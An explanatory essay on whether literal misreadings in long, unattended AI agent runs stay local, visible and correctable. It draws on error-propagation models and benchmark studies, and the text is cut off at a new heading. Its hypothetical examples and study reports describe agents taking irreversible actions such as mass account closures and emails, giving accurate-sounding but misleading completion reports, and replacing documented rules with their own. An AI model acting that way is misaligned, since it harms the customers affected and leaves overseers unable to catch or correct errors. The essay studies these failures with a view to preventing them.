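# Whether literal misreadings stay local and visible in long unattended AI agent runs

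## What a literal misreading is and why it is said to be easy to catch

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to do things like search a database, edit files, run programs or send messages. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out, so an agent that follows the exact wording will sometimes do what someone said rather than what they meant. Some argue that this is the better kind of mistake, because anyone who reads the instruction can see what went wrong and fix it. This argument is most persuasive when a person is following the agent's work as it happens. Agents now often work for hours with nobody watching, and it is much less clear that the argument holds in those cases.

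### Runs that nobody watches

In an agent run, an AI model carries out one task by repeatedly reasoning about what to do, acting through a tool, and reading the result. Each of these cycles is a step. A run is unattended when no one looks at the steps between the instruction and the final report, even if someone reads the report carefully.

Some software developers already work this way. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day. The agent sorts reported issues, repairs failing checks and writes new features across eight code repositories. It submits each change as a pull request, a proposal that takes effect only after Holloran reviews and merges it. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built eleven features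 of a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Another agent managed them, approving each plan and merging each finished feature. The model was working for only 26% of the night, and the agents spent the rest waiting. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Such agents may never produce a final report.

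The best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

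That number is the time a skilled person would need, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January METR (2026) put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and noted that horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the spread between individuals would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same holds for the newest figure, 27 hours could be 12 or 62. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis, so the trend towards longer tasks looks more reliable than any single estimate.

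A more important limitation for literal misreadings is that METR builds its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check, so the wording matches the intention by design. A horizon of 27 hours is good evidence that an agent can follow a clear instruction through a long task, but little evidence of how it would handle an unclear one. It does show that an agent can now do a lot of work based on a misunderstanding before it reports back.

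### What counts as a literal misreading

A literal misreading is an action that fits the words of an instruction but not what the person giving it meant. Suppose that on 5 January a manager tells an agent to close the accounts of customers "with no orders this year", meaning the 1,500 who have not ordered for twelve months. If the agent takes "this year" to mean the calendar year, it closes the account of every customer who has not ordered since 1 January. That is 9,800 of the company's 10,000 customers, including 8,300 the manager wanted to keep.

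All 1,500 dormant customers are among the 9,800, since anyone who has bought nothing for twelve months has also bought nothing since New Year. If the manager looks up a few customers known to be dormant, the manager will find their accounts closed, as they should be. The mistake would show only in accounts that should have stayed open. On 31 December the same sentence would have picked out almost exactly the right people, so a manager who had used it then without trouble would have had some reason to trust it.

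The alternative to literal reading is to act on inferred intent, which is the agent's estimate of what the person wants, based on the instruction and its context. The agent might take account of the date, judge that the person probably doesn't want to lose 98% of the customers, and settle on twelve months. It might instead settle on six, or spare customers who once spent a lot. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*, their study of how delegated work departs from what users expect, that some interpretation is unavoidable. People describe tasks in high-level, under-specified language, so the agent has to work out what the request covers, which actions to take and how to report them.

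Other failures can look much the same to a customer whose account has vanished, but different checks catch them. If the agent correctly settled on twelve months but then compared dates in the wrong column of the database, it made an execution error. The result fits neither the words nor the meaning of the instruction, and anyone who tests the query against the agent's own plan can find the error. If the manager had added "leave wholesale customers alone" and the agent closed the wholesale accounts anyway forty steps later, it forgot an instruction, and comparing its actions with the text will show this. An agent exceeds its authority when it does something nobody gave it permission to do, such as writing off the customers' unpaid invoices along the way. Mittal and colleagues list this as a separate failure. The agent that closes 9,800 accounts has stayed within its permissions, because the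 manager told it to close accounts.

A literal misreading is awkward because the action agrees with the text of the instruction. Somebody could compare the record with the instruction line by line and find a match at every point.

The boundary is somewhat blurry. Many English speakers say "this year" when they mean the past twelve months, and that reading could also be called literal. The term works best where one reading is plainly closer to the words and the other depends on knowing something about what the speaker is trying to achieve.

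### The argument for literal agents

The case for a literal agent starts with its predictability. Anyone who has the instruction, the date and the order records can work out in advance which accounts the agent will close. Any mistake is in a sentence the manager wrote and can permanently fix by specifying "no orders in the past twelve months". A truly literal agent will also repeat the mistake every time it gets the same sentence, so a trial on a copy of the database would expose it.

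Literal errors can also be large, which makes them easier to notice. A list of 9,800 names out of 10,000 looks absurd. An agent that guessed at the manager's purpose and settled on nine months might produce a list of 2,100, which is also wrong but close to what the manager expected. To correct that list, the manager would have to discover that the agent had guessed, and then find out what the guess was. The inferring agent may therefore be wrong less often but harder to catch when it is wrong.

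The closest published statement of this view is in Anthropic's post introducing a new constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic writes that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". An action can have all three qualities and still be impossible to undo. The passage concerns rules that a developer sets for a model, not requests from a user, and it does not defend literalism in general. Anthropic keeps such rules for some especially high-stakes behaviours, and warns in the same post that rules can go wrong in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly.

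The argument contains three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. One is that the error stays local, affecting little beyond the action in which it occurs. A wrong filter in a draft that somebody throws away is local. In the customer case, a single wrong filter affects 8,300 accounts, and it could affect later work as well. If the agent's next job is to forecast revenue from the remaining customers, the forecast will be wrong too, even if the agent makes no new mistakes.

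The error is also said to be visible, but that depends on who is looking. The manager had both the sentence and the date and still did not see the problem, or they would have written something else. A careful reader could have predicted the error, but the actual reader may not notice it. The number is also absurd partly because of the season. If the instruction had gone out in September, the literal list would have been too long by a smaller margin, and the count might not have stood out.

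*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, separates failures that show in the agent's behaviour from specification-relative ones, which a reader can recognise only by comparing the agent's work with what was required. Literal misreadings are hard to recognise this way because the manager never wrote down the requirement that the agent violated.

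The remaining claim is that the error is correctable. Rewriting the instruction takes a minute, but that only corrects the next run. Whether anybody can repair the current run depends on what the agent did. A state-changing action alters files, records, accounts or messages, whereas a search only reads them. A state-changing action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect using what the agent or its user still has, so reversibility depends partly on backups. Closing an account is reversible if the company can reopen it with its history intact, and irreversible if closure wiped the history and no copy exists. Nobody can unsend an email telling 8,300 good customers that their accounts are gone, even if the accounts can be reopened.

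Each of these three claims needs its own evidence when an agent runs unattended. They are easy to believe when somebody is watching. A manager who sees 9,800 names appear on the screen will stop the agent before it closes anything, and the mistake wastes only a minute.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the opposing worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*. He remarked that many old tales assume that magic is literal-minded. In one of them, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son, who has just died in the machinery of a factory. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

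Wiener adds the problem of timing to the fables. He allows that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may do so only after it has finished, when criticism is no longer useful. He compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. An off switch is little help to an operator who does not know when to press it. Wiener concludes that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that its operators lack the information to step in before it finishes, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they gave it is the one they really want.

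The best point in the argument for literal agents is that their mistakes are easy to recognize, and this is true in the bottle factory example. Maximum productivity is about as clear as a goal can be, and the factory's owner would have understood the mistake at a glance. The example still answers the argument directly, because he learned of the mistake too late.

Still, Wiener offers parables and no measurements, and much of the article is about machines that learn to play games such as checkers and come to surprise their programmers. The condition also matters a good deal. Holloran's agents work unwatched, but their code changes wait as pull requests, so a misreading in the code does harm only if the person who reviews it misses it. An agent that acts on live customer accounts doesn't wait for review. How far the warning applies to present-day agents depends on how far errors spread, how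 soon a sign of them appears, and what can still be restored when somebody notices, none of which Wiener could have known.

### What developers tell their models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks its models to be strictly literal. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. In agentic work, they should fill in details that an instruction leaves out "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". At Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It also says Claude should take special care before destructive actions in autonomous work, since the moment before such an action is when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

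Both companies lean towards having models infer intent, and try to limit the damage from bad guesses by asking them to be careful about consequences. A model that followed either document well ought to question what "this year" means on 5 January, or at least stop before closing 98% of the accounts. The documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and agents may behave differently.

### Placing the error in time

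Zhao and colleagues mark three moments in a failed run that help in judging whether somebody could have caught an error. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the run's failure. It need not be the first error, since agents recover from some mistakes. In half of the failed runs they annotated, the decisive error came by step 7. Lock-in is the step after which the annotators observed no recovery. The first visible sign is the first step at which something in the run's record shows that the run has gone wrong.

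The customer case might go like this.

| Step | What the agent does | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Opens the customer database and finds where it stores orders | |
| 3 | Writes a filter for customers with no order dated 1 January or later | Decisive error |
| 4 | Saves the matching names to a file without counting them | |
| 5 | Looks up ten of the names, finds no January orders, and accepts the list | Lock-in |
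| 6–15 | Closes the accounts in ten batches of 980 | |
| 16 | Counts the accounts still open and gets 200 | First visible sign |
| 17 | Reports that it has closed all accounts with no orders this year | |

Zhao and colleagues call the steps from decisive error to lock-in the fix window, and the steps from lock-in to first visible sign the observability lag. Here the fix window is two steps and the lag is eleven. In their illustrative example, the three moments fall at steps 4, 7 and 14, which gives a window of three and a lag of seven.

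At step 5, the agent checks the list against the words of the instruction, and the list passes. It never returns to the question after that, so lock-in falls at this step. Yet the agent has not closed any accounts, and a person could still step in without losing anything. Zhao and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that they saw no recovery afterwards, which does not prove that recovery was impossible. Lock-in is therefore different from irreversibility. If each closure sends the customer an email, the first irreversible action comes at step 6, one step after lock-in and ten steps before the first visible sign.

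The first visible sign also depends on the reader. The manager would be alarmed to see 200 open accounts, but someone who knows only the instruction would assume those were the accounts left over. The sign can also appear before lock-in, as Zhao and colleagues allow. If the agent had printed the number of names next to the total number of customers at step 4, the sign would have come twelve steps sooner, while every account was still open.

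As it is, the manager sees only step 17, which accurately reports that the agent has closed all accounts with no orders this year. A failed run whose last step looks correct on its own is a silent failure. Literal misreadings can easily cause silent failures because the agent can describe what it did in the same words as the instruction. The manager saw nothing wrong with those words when they wrote them, so they may not notice the mistake when the agent repeats them.

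## Simple models of how one misreading spreads through a run

Whether a literal misreading stays local depends on how many later steps rely on it and whether anything corrects the run. Simple models are useful for studying this, partly because their flaws are easy to see. Researchers built them for errors in general, whereas misreadings are an unusual kind of error.

### Independent errors

The simplest model assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, so it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 50 steps right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and it drops below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the task length that an agent completes with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). Raising accuracy per step from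 99% to 99.9% increases the length an agent has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error makes the task fail. Real agents break both assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues use the formula only for illustration. Misreadings pose a more basic problem for it. The agent that closed 9,800 accounts made one mistake, in its reading of "this year", and then did the rest of the job almost perfectly. A higher p would not have helped, because an agent that made the same misreading and then executed flawlessly would still have closed all 8,300 accounts that it should have left alone. A less accurate agent might have crashed halfway and left a few thousand of them open.

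*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case in its catalogue of agent failures. Asked to "show churned users", an agent treated everyone who had not logged in for 30 days as churned, although the organisation defined churn differently. Any later query that uses the resulting list will give a wrong answer, even if the query itself is correct. These wrong answers share one cause, so their number depends on how often the agent used the list and little on its error rate per step.

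### Errors that make further errors likelier

A two-state model drops the assumption that steps are independent. Each step is either correct or wrong, and the chance that the next step is wrong depends on whether the current one is. Let a be that chance after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values of 3.0% for a and 40.4% for b on software tasks.

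Over a long run, the agent enters the wrong state as often as it leaves it. If w is the long-run share of wrong steps, then (1 − w) × a = w × (1 − b), which gives w = a / (a + 1 − b). With the software rates, w is 0.030 / 0.626, or about 4.8%. A stretch of wrong steps ends at each step with probability 1 − b, so its mean length is 1 / 0.596, or about 1.7 steps.

The same study gives rates for computer use, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a pair of rates for mistakes in tracking a problem's state within a model's written reasoning.

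| Setting | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Long-run share wrong | Mean wrong stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | 3.0% | 40.4% | 4.8% | 1.7 steps |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 11.2% | 2.4 steps |
| Written reasoning | 3.1% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 1.1 steps |

When errors cluster, more runs have none. An agent that starts from a correct step and follows the software rates has a 22% chance of 50 clean steps (0.97⁵⁰). If the same 4.8% of steps were wrong but the errors were independent, the chance would be about 9%. But the rates probably exaggerate how much one error causes the next, because they pool many tasks, and a hard task will produce many wrong steps even if no error causes another.

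These figures may understate how far a literal agent's misreading spreads, even though a wrong stretch of less than two steps sounds very local. Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Once the agent has accepted its list of accounts, closing the next batch is sensible given everything it knows. An annotator could therefore reasonably mark the filter as wrong and every closure after it as correct.

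The 17-step account run from the previous section would then contain one wrong step (5.9% of the total), in a stretch of length one. Although the agent is still acting on that mistake, it makes no new ones, so the model's measures would show an ordinary run with a quick recovery.

### A model's own earlier errors

One explanation for the clustering is that language models continue the patterns in their context, including patterns of error. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge and no planning by the model, which left almost no other source of error. In their first set of models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect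 on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below one half within 15 turns.

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, any loss came from length. Accuracy dropped further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy from length but were still less accurate when their history contained errors.

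Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering kept their accuracy steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may have protected them. Deleting old turns helped the models that don't reason first, while asking models to check their previous work gave mixed results.

An adding task is very different from real agent work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is hard to say objectively which steps were correct in such tasks.

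Current agents mostly run on reasoning models, and later evidence is mixed on whether reasoning protects a model from errors already in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an incorrect draft solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked them to solve the same problem. On hard questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, one bad draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. That set had only 13 questions, and on some other sets the two larger models lost no accuracy, so the evidence that bad drafts hurt them is weak. The effect on the open-weight models was large, and most of it remained even when they were explicitly warned that the draft was wrong.

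The two experiments differ in how the earlier error relates to the new work. In the adding task, each turn has a new word to look up, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' experiment the bad draft is an attempt at the same question the model has to answer. A misreading seems more like the bad draft, because the agent rereads its own interpretation whenever it consults its plan.

Recent correct work may not cancel the effect of an early error either. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) edited a model's earlier output in a task that required translating DNA letters one by one. The correctness of the whole output so far affected the next letter about twice as much as the correctness of the last ten letters. Corrupting correct letters also hurt accuracy more than fixing wrong ones improved it.

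By contrast, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. An error in the history can evidently help if the agent noticed and dealt with it. Few literal misreadings will help in this way, because the agent has no reason to think anything went wrong.

Self-conditioning affects whether a model makes further slips, so even a complete cure for it would not correct a misreading, which carries forward without any new slip. An error in the adding task used by Sinha and colleagues carries forward in the same way. They score a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model is off by 10 at turn 3 and makes no further slips, every later total will also be off by 10, but turns 4 to 100 will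 all count as correct.

### Contamination and recovery

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a whole run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b. With q set to 0.03 and b to 0.05 for illustration, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance that a run survives 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

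A misreading of the instruction puts the run in the contaminated state almost from the start. The run then either recovers, with probability r / (r + b), or fails. With b at 0.05, the probability of recovery is 5/6 when r is 0.25, 1/2 when r is 0.05, and 0 when r is 0. Literal misreadings push r towards zero. Agents often recover because an error message or a failed test shows that something has broken, but nothing breaks when an agent closes a valid account that its owner wanted to keep.

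Contamination can also persist outside the agent's own record. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped runs just after an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. In some versions they rewrote the record to show the earlier agent entering the right value, which hid the wrong value still in the grid. The new model then got 44% of its next targets right, compared with 50% when the record showed the true history.

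Agents declared the job done in 1,074 of the runs that supplied these cases. In 393 of those (37%), the grid still held a wrong value that the software had confirmed to the agent as set. This was an artificial benchmark with adjustable difficulty, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. It does show that a confirmation is weak evidence that a value is correct when it only means that the system accepted the entry.

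### The commitment bound

Sometimes a correction does arrive, but late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a limit on how much it can then be worth. They imagine an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Let V(0) be the value of learning the right meaning at the start and V(t) the value of learning it after t actions. The bound is

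V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t), the commitment, is the share of the actions so far that depend on the misread item. If 60% of them do, the correction keeps at most 40% of its original value. It may keep less, because the agent also has to reconcile its old work with the new information. Gulati and colleagues expect a misunderstood goal to raise C(t) quickly, since everything follows from the goal, and a missing input to raise it more slowly. They built an experiment on these predictions, supplying the missing information at set points in a run.

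The bound assumes that nobody can undo committed actions. It also counts every action equally, so looking up a name counts as much as closing 200 accounts.

### The account example, batch by batch

In a slower version of the account run, the agent closes 200 accounts per batch over 49 batches. Of the 9,800 closures, 8,300 are wrong, or about 85%. If the list is in random order, each batch contains about 169 customers whom the manager wanted to keep.

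Suppose first that the closures are reversible, and that a manager who spots the mistake reopens the accounts at once. All the wrongly closed accounts come back, however late the check is, but their holders lose access until then. If a batch takes an hour, accounts from the first batch have been shut for nine hours when the tenth one finishes, and for 48 hours at the end. The total lost access grows roughly with the square of the delay.

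Now suppose that each closure also sends the customer an email. The only way to reduce that harm is to stop the remaining batches.

| Time of check | Wrong closures so far | Wrong closures prevented | Account-hours lost if reopened at once | Share of wrong emails prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After batch 1 | 169 | 8,131 | 0 | 98% |
| After batch 10 | 1,694 | 6,606 | about 7,600 | 80% |
| At the end | 8,300 | 0 | about 199,000 | 0% |

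Catching the misreading at the end of the run instead of at batch 10 multiplies the number of wrong closures by about five and the lost access by 26. Reversible errors are therefore still worth catching early, though a late catch also prevents a great deal of harm. Sent emails can't be taken back, so a check at the end only allows the company to apologise.

The example also shows a flaw in the commitment bound. After batch 1 the agent has taken six actions, and four of them depend on the misreading: writing the filter, saving the list, checking it and closing the batch. C(t) is therefore two thirds, so a correction should keep at most a third of its value. But it still prevents 98% of the wrong emails, because 48 batches lie ahead. The bound works here if C(t) is instead the share of all the closing batches that the agent has already carried out. That share is 1/49 after batch 1, which leaves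 98%, and 10/49 after batch 10, which leaves 80%. Even this bound is too low when closures are reversible, because it gives a correction at the end no value.

How one measures value also matters. If the manager would consider the job a failure as soon as one good customer received the email, a correction after batch 1 is already worthless. Gulati and colleagues measure value by whether the agent completes the task, which is closer to this all-or-nothing standard than to a count of emails.

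An early check helps only if the error shows up in what the checker looks at. Someone who knows what the manager meant and checks three closed accounts at random will find at least one wrong closure more than 99% of the time. But if the database returns the customers with the oldest last order first, the 1,500 dormant customers fill the first seven and a half batches. Someone who checks all 200 closures after batch 1 will find them correct, yet there will be 500 wrong closures by the end of batch 10.

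### When the error stays local

The same arithmetic gives a rough formula for the harm that remains after somebody has found the error and repaired what they can:

harm = m × w × min(n, d) × (1 − u).

Here m is the number of accounts that each dependent step alters, and w is the share of them that the agent should have left alone. The number of steps that depend on the misreading is n, and the agent takes d of them before someone or something stops it. The share of the wrong effects that the company can undo is u. With emails and no check, the result is 200 × 0.85 × 49 × 1, or roughly 8,300. A check after batch 10 replaces 49 with 10.

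The error stays local if n is small and each step has a small effect, as when an agent misreads the date format in one heading that nothing else uses. A small n isn't enough by itself, because an agent that closes all 9,800 accounts with a single command has an n of one and does the same damage.

A misreading also stays local if d is small, which requires early feedback that tests the meaning of the instruction. A confirmation that the database has closed 200 accounts comes early but doesn't test the meaning, because it would look the same if the manager had wanted all of them closed. A limit on the share of customers an agent may remove without approval would catch this misreading before the first batch, but it would miss one that produced a list of plausible length.

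Finally, a misreading stays local if u is close to one. The value of u depends on everything the action set off, including effects outside the agent's own system. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its committed external effects. An agent restored to the moment before batch 1 would not remember sending the emails and might send them again.

These factors multiply, so a very favourable value for one can make up for bad values for the others. An agent working on a disposable copy of the database can misread the instruction for all 49 batches without hurting anyone, if it sends no real emails. When the agent works on live accounts and nobody is watching, d equals n unless a test, a limit or another program interrupts the run.

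## Experiments comparing literal execution with inferring intent

An agent that infers what people want should make fewer literal misreadings, but it can also guess wrong. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same tasks and told them either to carry out the instruction exactly as written or to treat it as evidence of what the user needs.

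### How TiGanEval works

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements, which are conditions that the finished work must meet and software can check. The user's first message covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. An agent can find the rest in the project's code and records, or by running experiments. AI agents converted fully specified tasks into this form, and human experts then reviewed every task.

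Each model works under three conditions:

- **Literal.** The prompt tells the agent to treat the owner's explicit requests as the complete specification. It may read the project's records to find the right code, but not to infer further requirements. It must leave unmet requirements alone even if fixing them would improve the project.
- **Partial.** The agent gets the same incomplete message, but the prompt describes the owner's messages as evidence that may be partial or wrong. The agent has to investigate and decide for itself what to deliver.
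- **Full.** The prompt is the same as in Partial, but the message spells out all five requirements.

Another language model plays the user. It is given its character's beliefs about the project, its earlier messages to the agent, and whatever the character has just seen. Under Literal and Partial, the agent can submit its work up to four times. After each failed submission, the software selects the most important unmet requirement and gives the simulated user a prewritten description of the trouble this would cause. The simulated user then writes a new message to the agent. Neither the simulated user nor the agent is shown the list of requirements or the score.

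Liu and colleagues explain the idea with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". A literal agent writes and submits code that resends the payment after a timeout. But the shop's request logs show that most payments that timed out had gone through and only the response was lost, so the new code charges many customers twice. The owner sees an order with two charges and complains, and the agent gets another try.

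An agent that reads the logs before writing any code can find out that the order has already been paid for. It then completes the order without charging again, and the owner never has to learn that double charging was a risk.

### Literal agents did worse

The score is the percentage of the five requirements that the work meets, and a task counts as a success only if the work meets all five. Liu and colleagues tested twelve models, but the four small ones failed almost everything even with full instructions, so the useful comparisons come from the other eight. At the first submission, inferring agents scored 15.7 to 34.1 points higher than literal agents running the same model. After four submissions, they were still ahead by 7.2 to 24.1 points.

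Here are the results for three of the models, with success rates in brackets.

| Model | Literal, first | Literal, fourth | Partial, first | Partial, fourth | Full, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9 (3.1%) | 48.8 (14.1%) | 48.8 (10.9%) | 61.9 (29.7%) | 88.8 (64.1%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7 (3.1%) | 60.6 (23.4%) | 68.8 (21.9%) | 84.7 (59.4%) | 92.2 (75.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50.3 (18.8%) | 68.4 (39.1%) | 66.3 (25.0%) | 80.0 (60.9%) | 94.4 (81.3%) |

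In an unattended run, the first submission matters most because it is what the user returns to. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, met every requirement in only 3.1% of tasks when it followed instructions literally. Inferring intent raised that to 10.9%, still far below the 64.1% it achieved when all the requirements were written down. All eight models did better when they inferred intent, but none of them inferred it well.

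After three rounds of feedback, the literal agents had roughly caught up with where the inferring agents started by reading the project properly. In six of the eight models, the literal agent's fourth submission scored no higher than the inferring agent's first.

### Were literal errors easier to correct?

If the argument for literal agents is right, feedback should help them more than it helps inferring agents, and in absolute terms it did. Between the first and fourth submissions, literal agents gained more points than inferring agents with all eight models. Kimi-K3, for example, gained 25.9 points when literal and 15.9 when inferring.

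But the literal agents also had more left to fix. In five models, the inferring agents recovered a larger share of the points still missing after the first submission, and in three the literal agents did. Even this comparison is rough, because the inferring agents had already met the requirements that were easiest to discover, so their remaining ones were probably harder. TiGanEval gives little reason to think that literal errors are easier to correct.

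Liu and colleagues also tracked whether the inferring agents fixed the requirements that a user's complaint pointed to. The eight models fixed 45% of them at the next submission and another 15% at the one after, but did not fix the other 40% at either. The models could usually meet the requirements in that last group, since they met 84% of them when the instruction stated them in full.

The complaints were a problem because they described symptoms rather than the rules the code had to follow. In one task, the user reported that a connection had not gone back to the shared pool after a response ended. The rule was that the agent's code must close each response exactly once, whether reading it finishes, fails or stops halfway. An agent can fix and test the case in the complaint and still break the rule in the others.

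A literal agent can even fail to make any progress. In a task about a nightly check of server settings, the owner asked for a comparison that ignored the order in which servers listed them. The project's rule also covered how the program should store the settings, but GPT-5.6-Luna, following the request literally, stored them in raw form. It failed all five requirements in all four submissions. When the same model inferred requirements, it met one in the first submission, three in the second, four in the third and all five in the fourth.

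Agents that inferred intent also made some mistakes that persisted. Liu and colleagues read 100 failed runs from the Partial condition. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own and kept using it across submissions. In another 21, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but never acted on it. The first 25 runs fit the literalist's worry about hidden guesses quite well.

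After the first submission, no model met more than 17.6% of its remaining unstated requirements before a user complained about them.

### What TiGanEval leaves out

Liu and colleagues created the literal agent in these experiments as a control, using a prompt that forbids it to act on problems it comes across. Few people would give an agent such an order. Unlike the Partial prompt, this prompt also never mentions that the agent can ask the owner questions. Some of the gap between the conditions may therefore come from asking questions, or from the ban on fixing visible problems. An agent that simply takes words at face value might do better than this one.

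TiGanEval also covers failures other than literal misreadings. The manager who wrote "no orders this year" knew which customers to keep, but many of the benchmark's users don't know everything their project requires, and some are mistaken about what is wrong. An agent may understand what such a user means and still deliver something they can't use.

Most importantly, Liu and colleagues assume that somebody notices the error. Whenever a submission fails, the simulated user receives an accurate description of one bad consequence. In a real shop, the owner might first hear of the double charges from an angry customer weeks later, or never hear of them. The experiments therefore test whether an agent can correct an error once the user has seen it.

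In these experiments, a correction also counts as complete if the next version of the work passes, even if earlier harm, such as charging customers twice, has not been undone. How much a correction helps also depends on when it arrives, and here it always came after the agent had delivered a finished piece of work.

These limits affect what the scores mean for unattended runs, but the ranking of the two approaches looks reliable. Liu and colleagues ran the full evaluation three times for two of the models, and scores typically varied by 4.3 points or less between repeats. The smallest gap between the two approaches on first submissions was 15.7 points.

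The results on research tasks suggest that feedback helps less when errors are harder to see. A missing software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program, but omitting a research requirement about sample ranges or controls doesn't break anything. Feedback raised the score of a literal GPT-5.6-Sol by 25 points on the software tasks (from 38.5 to 63.5) but by only 3.4 points on the research tasks (from 20.8 to 24.2), even though the simulated user complained in both.

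### How often real instructions are incomplete

Because benchmark designers choose how incomplete their instructions are, Liu and colleagues also checked some real ones. They randomly sampled 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

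That second figure is less encouraging for unattended agents than it looks. The annotators counted a requirement as inferable if the evidence appeared at any point before the user stated it, including in errors and results from earlier in the session. The sessions averaged about 17 user messages, and some of that evidence existed only because the user was steering the agent, so an agent working alone from the first instruction would have had less evidence.

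In the full collection of almost 18,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents seldom stopped to ask for clarification. Not all of the developers' pushback concerned misunderstandings, and developers who volunteer to publish their sessions may be unusually attentive. But in an unattended run, all of those corrections would come after the agent had finished, if at all.

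### Agents that do more than they were asked

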